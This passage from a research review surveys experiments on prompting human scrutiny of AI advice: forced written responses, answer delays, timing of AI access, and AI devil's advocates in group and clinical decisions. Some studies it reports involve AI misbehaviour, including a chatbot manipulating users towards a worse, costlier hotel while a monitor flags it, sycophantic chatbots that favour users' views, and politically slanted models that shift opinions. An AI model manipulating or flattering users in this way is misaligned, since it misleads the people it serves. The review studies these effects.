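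Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions exercise might work. One participant had skimmed the draft and did not know where to start checking it. The exercise sent them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the task materials. Several people said they used the exercise to understand how the AI had reached its plan. The what-if questions also led people to examine the plan, but one participant found them more work than expected and another said they interrupted their train of thought.

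### When a written response adds nothing

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether forcing people to think protects them against manipulation, rather than against unintended errors. The 150 participants talked with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, such as a lower-rated, more expensive hotel, while a separate AI system monitored the conversation. One group got a warning when the system detected manipulation, and a second group also had to write a response. Two more groups learned about manipulation beforehand, with or without a writing exercise, and a control group got no help.

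The control group followed 71.7% of the chatbot's recommendations. The warning alone cut this to 53.7%. People who got the warning with a required written response followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that this combination would protect people best. People given the advance lesson followed about 60% of the recommendations, with or without the writing.

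With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that writing a response may have distracted people from the warning, but they did not measure attention. Forcing people to think may also add little when a warning already names the problem. In the meal experiment, by contrast, nothing told people which suggestions to doubt.

Other evidence is also discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which forcing people to think before accepting advice did not reduce a biased AI's effect on their decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people assign to language models, cites work in which such forcing made people more likely to defer to a machine. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop noticing warnings that appear too often.

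### Doctors who decide first

Most of these participants were ordinary people doing low-stakes online tasks. Professionals may tolerate more friction, as one researcher told Communications of the ACM, while users of consumer products tend to abandon systems that demand effort. Professionals also have more knowledge to help them recognise bad advice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis before or after forming their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use it from the start. The 43 in the decide-first group worked out their own answers with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave those answers to the AI. It offered its own analysis, set out where it agreed and disagreed with theirs,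 and invited discussion. Physicians worked through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the decide-first group 82%. The difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient. Deciding first also took about a minute longer per case, although that difference could be due to chance.

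Both groups scored above the 75% that physicians achieved with ordinary resources. That baseline comes from the decide-first group's own initial answers, so part of its seven-point improvement could come from a second look at the case. Under the break-even rule, there is little reason to expect deciding first to work better here, because the AI alone scored well above the physicians without it, at 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section.

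Physicians in the trial's decide-first group pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not, so its answer may have been biased towards the physician's. A designer who wants two independent judgments could have the AI commit to its answer before it receives the user's.

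*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 97 participants, mostly in France, three-quarters of whom were kidney specialists. The 53 clinicians in the AI group gave their own diagnoses for difficult kidney cases, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise. The suggestions were fixed, so they could not shift towards the clinician's view. The other 44 participants worked without AI. After revision, the AI group included the correct diagnosis among its top three in 57.5% of responses, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

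Of 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Clinicians were probably slightly less resistant to wrong advice than this suggests, because the 69 seem to include cases in which the AI was also right. They erred more often by rejecting good advice, correcting only 85 of the 178 responses in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Berger and colleagues also found that people who disagreed with an AI tended to reject good advice. The trial had no AI-first group, so it cannot show whether deciding first made clinicians more likely to keep their own answers.

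Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group was right in 25.4% of responses, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, even though the two groups had similar backgrounds. The clinicians in the AI group may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, software that requires a first attempt does not ensure that people put effort into it. The gap could also reflect chance differences between the groups.

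Making a first attempt also doesn't protect people when they and the AI make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect termed "false confirmation" in the study. A patient who wrongly suspects flu may likewise become more certain of it if a chatbot agrees, whichever opinion came first.

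Some professionals already underuse AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a conference talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but access to its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Making these radiologists question the AI more would probably have reduced their accuracy.

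### Forcing only some decisions

Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the X-rays on which it is confident, and that clinicians read the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the system use forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of selection in *Who Should I Trust*. They point out that an AI's confidence alone is not enough to decide when people should doubt it. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 50% chance, the person should still follow the AI. So the researchers estimated both chances for each case in a task that involved using details such as someone's age and job to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year.

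To estimate the person's chance of being right, the system collected their answers to a few cases and inferred the rules they seemed to be using, such as a rule that links more education to higher income. The person could correct these rules. The system then applied them to similar past cases with known answers and counted how often they gave the right answer, giving more weight to the closest matches. The researchers used forcing to encourage independent thought when the person was more likely to be right, and anchoring to draw people towards the AI's answer when the AI was more likely to be right.

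In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using these estimates, including simply displaying them. With all three, people trusted the AI more appropriately than in the comparison conditions, especially when its advice was wrong. All three also improved how well the person and the AI performed together, which forcing every decision had not done in the meal experiment. The method needs past cases with known answers and a sample of each user's decisions. A bank that assesses loans might have both, but chatbots usually have neither because they get new kinds of questions so often.

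## Experiments that delay answers or postpone access

An assistant can hold an answer back for a few seconds after someone asks for it, or it can stay switched off until the person has worked on the task for a while. Both are often called delay, but they require different things of the user. During a ten-second pause, a user who has already asked the question may simply wait. Someone who gets a chatbot only for the last ten minutes of a half-hour task has to spend the first twenty reading, thinking and writing without it.

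### Pauses before an answer

The idea of a deliberately slow algorithm comes from Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They argued that a quick response suits a word processor, but perhaps not an algorithm that helps someone decide on parole. In online and in-person experiments, people judged simple images with advice from a fast or slow algorithm. When the responses were slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate, and to compare the two.

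If a delay makes people follow good advice more and bad advice less, it helps whether the AI is right or wrong. But the experiments compared better algorithms with worse ones, so people may have noticed over several questions that a system was poor without being able to spot a good system's occasional mistakes. The task probably helped too, because people can keep working on their own estimate from a picture while they wait.

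Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people thought algorithms' predictions were less accurate when they were slow, and relied on them less. People regard prediction as hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they take slowness as a sign of effort, and therefore of quality, only when the forecast comes from a human.

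Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested delays before a chatbot's replies. Each of 240 US adults did three short tasks with GPT-4o. Half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Depending on their group, participants saw only a pulsing cursor for about 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

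The length of the pause did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent, how often they copied or pasted text, or how demanding they found the work, but it did affect how they rated the answers. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The gap between 2 and 9 seconds is about 0.3 standard deviations. People who waited 9 seconds also found the answers more useful than those who waited 2 seconds (6.44 compared with 6.19), although the same model generated all of them.

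Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. Tan and colleagues did not score the finished work or check whether people spotted mistakes, so they could have missed some benefit. Still, the pause alone seems to have prompted little extra thought in most users. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment may have looked more useful because it came before advice on a choice that people could already start making themselves.

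### Higher esteem without more scrutiny

A pause that makes an answer seem more thoughtful could lead people to check it less. In NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, Tan says a short pause can signal care even when the model hasn't changed. According to the article, people may therefore trust slower systems too much. Tan and colleagues also consider whether an artificial pause is deceptive, since users can't see how long the computation took. They recommend telling users about deliberate pauses or letting users control them.

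Such a pause could even improve accuracy without improving anyone's reasoning. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and a pause makes them five percentage points more likely to accept any advice they disagree with. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the pause adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0135 correct decisions per case and loses 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0035. The net gain is one correct decision per 100 cases, but the person also accepts more wrong answers. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the same pause causes a net loss of half a correct decision per 100 cases. Researchers who measure only overall accuracy could mistake this extra deference for reflection. Pauses may not have this effect at all, since trust ratings in Tan and colleagues' experiment did not vary with the wait.

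In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a much larger effect of delivery among visitors to compar:IA, a French government website for comparing answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had recently answered the same question, the site randomly either showed the stored answer or generated a new one, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it. Stored answers typically finished appearing in 0.3 seconds, and new ones in 4.3 seconds.

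The researchers found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also 12 percentage points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared at once. People may have given credit for visible effort, or may have found gradually appearing text easier to follow. The data cannot separate these explanations, and the difference matters because text that is easier to follow could also be easier to check.

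Waiting longer for an answer that was already appearing gradually did not detectably improve the answer's chance of winning. Chen and colleagues used day-to-day congestion at the model providers to estimate the effect of slower answers in 324,029 conversations on the same site. Their estimate for doubling the wait ranged from a decrease of 5.4 percentage points in the chance of winning to an increase of 1.4. This is compatible with the results on thoughtfulness, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, while congestion lengthened the total time until the last word.

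Doubling the wait also reduced the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. In 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, slower replies also made people less likely to continue. Some who stopped may have had what they needed, but a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to check a doubtful answer, so a delay meant to encourage scrutiny could reduce it.

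### Starting a decision alone

When people can't use the assistant for part of a task, they have to do some work before they have an answer to judge. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 online participants in the US to act as city council members. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to help with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether the city should accept.

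Participants worked from seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. The documents supported different sides, and some were irrelevant or unreliable. Participants had either 10 minutes, which people in pilot tests found rushed, or 30. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a GPT-4o chatbot, loaded with all the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

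Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for invented claims, writing errors and repetition. A language model scored the essays, and its counts agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 100 participants. After the essay, participants wrote down the main idea of every document they could remember, for up to seven points.

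| Average score | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot early scored 1.9 points higher than those who had it late, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. People who had it throughout also did significantly better than the late group. Neither the early group nor the group with access throughout did significantly better than people without AI, so the experiment is stronger evidence against late access under time pressure than for early access. The late group had the chatbot for just over three minutes, and 38% of them reported using it little or not at all.

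With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The two groups that started alone averaged about 1.2 points more than the two that started with the chatbot, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. No two groups differed significantly, and Zhi and colleagues call the result a trend. Pooling the groups in pairs gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The strongest evidence is that the effect of access timing depended significantly on how much time people had.

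With 30 minutes, the early and late groups both had about ten minutes with the chatbot and twenty without, and differed only in the order. Compared with the essays of people who had 10 minutes, the late group's essays contained 1.8 more arguments that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies, while the early group's contained only 0.3 more. People who had the chatbot throughout also opened fewer documents while writing than people without it (2.4 compared with 3.6), as one would expect if an early summary anchored their view of the case. Most of them had not asked the chatbot to make the decision, and many used it only to summarise or clarify the documents.

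With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less, recalling about one document fewer than people without it, a significant difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The early group remembered less too, but that difference fell just short of significance. The late group was in between. With 10 minutes, everyone remembered little and the groups did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of their critical thinking hardly varied with access to the chatbot, so they seem not to have noticed these effects.

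Late access made the essays more balanced but did not raise their scores above those of people working without AI. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Among participants given 30 minutes, the gap was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without AI, although both groups made about five arguments. One participant read the documents, decided, wrote the essay and then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed advantages the essay had left out, such as immediate financial relief, and the participant added them. This looks like a useful check, though a writer can also narrow the gap by pasting in opposing points without weighing them.

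The case for starting alone also rests more on improving the person's own thinking than on producing the best possible essay. Among people who had 30 minutes and the chatbot throughout, the chatbot's replies contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments and their essays contained 4.4. They could have made more arguments than any group did by copying everything the chatbot offered. Not everyone would use extra time as the participants did, either. The main experiment kept everyone on the task until time ran out, but people in a pilot test without a time limit took about 20 minutes.

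### Earlier results on writing and mathematics

Earlier studies also favoured delaying access to AI. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim, for example that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the beginning, and the others had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who started with GPT-4 produced fewer original ideas, stayed closer to its suggestions and had less confidence in their own creativity.

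The design itself accounts for part of the difference in originality, because only the group that started alone had to supply three ideas of its own. It also spent longer on the task, averaging about 12 minutes compared with under 10 for the other group. These differences don't explain the result on confidence as easily. A statistical analysis linked the benefits of starting alone to a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership, although participants reported these feelings only after finishing.

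Zhi and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which explanations from a language model improved test results most when students had first tried the practice problems themselves. In the comparison condition, students saw the correct answer before they attempted the problem. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, reports the same pattern. This result fits the generation effect. The experiment differs from the essay experiment because the aim of a practice problem is to do better on the next one.

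### When help comes too late

A late start can also be a mistake when people have plenty of time. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university. Each team had 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. They spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 on a final review.

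The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an AI assistant during the search, during the selection, throughout or not at all. A fifth group had it during the search with a warning against relying on it too much. Four raters with industry experience then scored every proposal for creativity without knowing which team had written it.

| AI access | Average creativity | Ideas after search | Proposals submitted |
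|---|---|---|---|
| During search (early) | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| During selection (late) | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Teams with early access scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than teams with late access, and 0.83 standard deviations higher than teams with no access. Late-access teams did not do detectably better than teams without AI, even though they had the assistant for as long as the early-access teams and used it about as much. Teams with full access did as well as those with early access.

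Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the AI's ideas arrived before or during the selection stage. Early teams had about 20 ideas to choose from and discarded most of them. Late teams entered the selection stage with about four and spent much of their time looking for more. In that stage, 29% of their requests were for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had the assistant throughout. About 5% of the text that late teams submitted matched anything they had before the selection stage, compared with 22% for teams without AI. More of the assistant's late output also went into the final document without appearing in the team's chat, so teammates may never have discussed it.

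The design does not completely isolate timing. Early and late teams also got somewhat different help, because the researchers told the assistant to generate ideas during the search stage and refine them during the selection stage. The teams with full access are a useful check, because they had the same assistant in the selection stage as the late teams but used it mostly to develop ideas they already had. The raters agreed only modestly, but early access stayed ahead of late access no matter which rater the researchers left out.

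These results seem to contradict those of the 30-minute essays, but the tasks and scoring differed. The essay writers had all the arguments in front of them and could find more by reading, while the design teams had to come up with their own ideas, which the AI could supply in bulk. Each extra valid argument added a point to an essay, whereas an extra proposal raised a team's average only if it scored above that average. If Huang and colleagues had added 0.1 points for each proposal, late access would have significantly outscored no access. In both experiments, late access to AI mainly added breadth, through missing counterarguments in the essays and extra products from the design teams.

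Teams with early access to AI produced better proposals but wrote down fewer ideas of their own, averaging 1.3 compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. The warning against relying on AI reduced the share of submitted sentences that closely matched its output from 65% to 47%, with no significant change in creativity. Early access is therefore a good choice for a team that needs a strong proposal by the end of the meeting, but it may be a poor choice for students practising coming up with ideas.

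### From one session to months of use

The researchers in the essay and design experiments assigned access schedules at random, so their results can show that a schedule caused a difference in that session's work. The reason for the difference is less clear because neither experiment had a matched-delay group, like the one Su and colleagues used, to separate the effect of working alone from the effect of waiting.

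None of the sessions lasted much longer than 40 minutes. Zhi and colleagues tested recall right after the essay and did not ask participants to decide a new case without AI. The experiments therefore cannot show whether someone who drafts alone every week becomes a better judge of evidence, or whether people who routinely wait for answers stop expecting instant ones. The effects on perception may fade. Tan and colleagues expect that people who regularly use fast, capable systems may stop treating a quick answer as a shallow one.

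The longest follow-up, by Chen and colleagues, covered only a week. Visitors to compar:IA who had waited longer for their first answers were about as likely as others to return on another day. To learn about longer-term effects, researchers would have to keep people on different access schedules for months and then compare their work without the assistant.

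## Experiments with assistants that argue back

An assistant can also reply at once, but with an objection. For example, someone who has decided to lend a cousin $5,000 asks whether the plan makes sense, and the assistant gives the best reasons not to lend the money. Unlike a delay, which only gives people time, an objection gives them something new to think about. It might help by supplying a fact they had missed, or just by making them more alert.

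### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups often settle on an answer too early because their members want to agree. A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate. Reviews by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that this can improve group decisions. But in 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned dissent is less effective than dissent from someone who believes the opposing view.

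In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier research for two reasons why people can struggle to play devil's advocate. People argue less persuasively for a position they do not believe, and they may worry that the group will stop accepting them. Devil's advocates also seem to do better when they ask open, critical questions than when they state an opinion.

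An AI advocate mostly resembles a person assigned to play devil's advocate, because its developer has told it to object and the people listening usually know this. Unlike a person in that role, it has no standing in the group to lose, and it can argue for either side equally readily.

Assigned and sincere objections also differ as evidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. An advocate assigned to object to every answer will object just as often when the model is right as when it is wrong, so the objection alone should leave a listener's confidence at 75%. Only the reasons behind it can change that. Now suppose a second model, which is right 80% of the time and makes unrelated errors, disagrees with the first. The first model is right and the second wrong in 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%. When they disagree,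 the first model is right only 15 times out of 35, or 43% of the time, so a listener should lose confidence in its answer even before hearing any reasons.

In most of the experiments below, the researchers told the AI which side to take, so its disagreement was of the uninformative kind.

### Groups predicting reoffending

Chiang and colleagues tested four AI advocates with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group started with three members, though some later lost one. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using details such as the defendant's age, race and criminal record. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from a model called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case in a text chat, members could change their predictions, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

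The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten adult offences from its training data. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases overall but only 48% of cases involving these defendants. Participants practised on eight cases before joining a group. RiskComp was right in six of them, and none came from the blind spot, so participants had some reason to trust the model and no warning about its weakness. Two of the eight cases that each group then discussed came from the blind spot.

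The advocates ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. Some objected to RiskComp's prediction and others to the group's initial majority view. Some gave three short criticisms at the start and then stopped, while the interactive ones followed the chat and replied whenever someone gave reasons for the position they had to oppose.

| Advocate | Number of groups | Result compared with no advocate (24 groups) |
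|---|---|---|
| Interactive, against the model | 28 | More accurate decisions, mainly on familiar cases |
| Opening criticisms, against the model | 28 | Possibly more use of correct advice, mainly in the blind spot |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | No clear effect |
| Opening criticisms, against the majority | 23 | No clear effect |

The interactive advocate that argued against the model raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Each decision is either right or wrong, so a standard deviation cannot be much more than 50 percentage points, and the gain was at most about seven points, or roughly half a case out of eight. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). If the advocates had no effect and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a *p*-value this low about 18% of the time.

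No advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong advice. In the blind spot, where RiskComp most needed challenging, the interactive advocate made no reliable difference. The researchers suggest this was because they had told the advocate RiskComp's predictions but nothing about the training data. One advocate did ask the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but the group had no way to answer it.

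RiskComp was also easy to challenge, because it was right only about 56% of the time across the pools of cases that the researchers drew on for the group discussions. Under the break-even rule, the same advocate would help less against a more accurate model, and might do harm.

The opening criticisms of the model may have made groups follow correct advice more often, although the effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.062). If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what one would expect criticism to do. Perhaps a criticism that people can easily answer makes its target look stronger.

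Chiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why arguing against the majority had no clear effect. GPT-3.5's arguments may have been too weak to change people's minds, or people may have lost confidence and become less willing to talk. Consistent with the second explanation, discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged the model. But with only 17 groups in that condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

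Groups whose advocate argued interactively against the model wrote almost 200 more words than groups without an advocate. Interactive advocates asked for evidence, brought particular members into the discussion and corrected misreadings of the case. They also repeated themselves and asked about facts that were not in the defendant's profile, and some groups began to ignore or mock them.

### Juniors and seniors

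In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether objections from an AI would make it easier for people who disagree with their group, but are afraid to say so, to speak up. They put 48 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told them that the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire, with instructions that steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o questioned the emerging consensus about every eight messages.

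People were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the AI objected, but they did not feel significantly safer about disagreeing. Their average safety rating rose only from 5.38 to 5.65 on a seven-point scale, and juniors still felt much less safe than seniors. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the objections led to better decisions.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes a larger experiment with 96 people. They probably include the 48 from Lee and colleagues' experiment, because the juniors' safety ratings with AI objections have the same average and standard deviation in both. The two results should therefore not count as independent evidence.

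In half of the larger experiment's groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. This was meant to let juniors disagree without risk, but their average safety rating was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI. Juniors saw the seniors pass over their opinions when the AI posted them. One senior explained that the AI's words carried less weight because it was not a person. Across the experiment, about 80% of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences.

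The relayed opinions were sincere, but the seniors could not tell them apart from the AI's automatic objections. Sincere dissent may therefore persuade people partly because they know a colleague believes it. If so, better arguments alone will not make an AI advocate as persuasive as a dissenting colleague.

### A facilitator that sometimes objects

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used objections as one of several kinds of help. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each person also had two ratings that the others lacked. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. But each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so the members had to share their information to find the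 best one.

In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without access to the candidates' ratings. After each message, it gave a usefulness score from 0 to 100 to each of three actions: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to contribute, or arguing for a rival to the group's favourite. It took the highest-scoring action if the score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

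Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with AI, whether the AI's messages were shared or private.

No group had an AI that only objected, so the experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed. They may not have been the main cause, because groups with the shared AI and groups with the private AI were equally accurate, even though 76% of people with the shared AI saw an objection, compared with 56% of those with the private AI. Almost everyone in both kinds of group received a summary. This is only a hint, because shared and private messages may also work differently in other ways.

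Although the AI played devil's advocate, it also seems to have helped groups agree. Groups with AI sent nearly 60% more messages supporting a choice than groups without it, after adjusting for how much they talked, and were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from winning over the last member of groups in which two had already found the answer.

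Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

### Politically slanted assistants

An assistant can also disagree with a person because it has a consistent point of view. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one, although they trusted it less than its help deserved. The benefits were larger when people encountered views opposed to their own.

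In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that people who talked with a liberal or conservative model were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its slant, even when that slant was contrary to their own politics. People who knew more about AI were swayed somewhat less, but the correlation was weak.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier version of this work, describes one task in which people divided a budget among four areas of government, sent their plan to the model for feedback and then made a final allocation. It also reports that the neutral model declined to take a position on 76% of questions in a standard political test, compared with 6% for the conservative model and none for the liberal one. The study therefore partly compares assistants that take sides with one that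 mostly declines to.

The two results are compatible. A budget has no correct answer, so a shift towards the model's slant is neither right nor wrong, but researchers can check whether someone has evaluated information accurately. Persuasion alone could make people more accurate. Suppose a reader's credibility ratings are ten points too high for claims that favour their own party. If an opposing assistant lowers those ratings by six points, the error falls to four, even if the reader has not thought any harder. If it lowers them by 20 points, they end up ten points too low, as inaccurate as before.

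On this account, an assistant that shares the reader's politics should make the error worse. If people also did better with such an assistant than with a neutral one, something else must have helped, such as closer attention to the task. The average benefit of partisan assistants does not show whether they did, because large gains from opposing assistants could outweigh losses from like-minded ones.

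The trials with 2,500 people also included a pair of assistants, one leaning to each side of the user's own view. Their influences should partly cancel out, so this design may be less likely to shift people's opinions, but Fisher and colleagues did not test it.

### Forecasts with different errors

A dissenting AI can be useful even if it is less accurate than the person it advises, provided that it makes different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when someone can safely use an AI's forecasts without knowing how good they are. Their condition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

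*γ* < *δh*

Here *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *h* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts due to error. If the condition holds, giving the AI some weight is certain to reduce the person's expected squared error. The largest guaranteed reduction is proportional to (*δh* − *γ*)².

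For example, if *δ* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.4, then *δh* is 0.2. If *γ* is 0.1, the person and the AI tend to err in the same direction, and *δh* − *γ* is 0.1. If *γ* is −0.1, they tend to err in opposite directions, and *δh* − *γ* is 0.3. The guaranteed improvement is then nine times as large, even though the AI's forecasts are no more closely related to the truth.

Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly the errors of GPT-5 models correlated with people's errors in forecasting. On ForecastBench questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96, so the AI could add almost nothing to people's forecasts. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Prompting the AI to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, respectively.

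For the social science experiments, the contrarian prompt made the AI's forecasts worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but more useful when combined with people's forecasts. After statistical adjustment, people's forecasts alone had an error of 0.0052. Adding the ordinary AI forecasts reduced it to 0.0051, and adding the contrarian ones reduced it to 0.0049. On ForecastBench, the contrarian forecasts reduced the combined error only from 0.154 to 0.153.

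The correlation became negative in only this one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, so telling a model to be contrarian is not a reliable way to get useful disagreement. Byun and Wilder also combined the forecasts with a formula, but people who saw a contrarian forecast might ignore it or give it far more weight than the formula did.

### Content or alertness

A direct test of why disagreement helps would compare four replies: an objection with reasons, the same reasons in a neutral tone, a bare "I disagree", and no reply. If disagreement helps by making people more alert, the bare "I disagree" should help about as much as the full objection. If it helps through the reasons it gives, the neutral version should help about as much as the full objection. None of these studies ran that comparison, but some ran comparisons similar to parts of it.

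In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested advice that gave people information without confronting them. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic, meaning more flattering and more supportive of the user's view.

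Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought users who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push users further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, but it did not significantly push users apart either.

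The likely reason is that the ordinary chatbot still gave people a lot to think about. If it made 163 supporting arguments for every 100 opposing ones, about 38% of its arguments opposed the user. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the results to the information people received. They found no evidence that extra time to think or a reaction against the flattery explained them.

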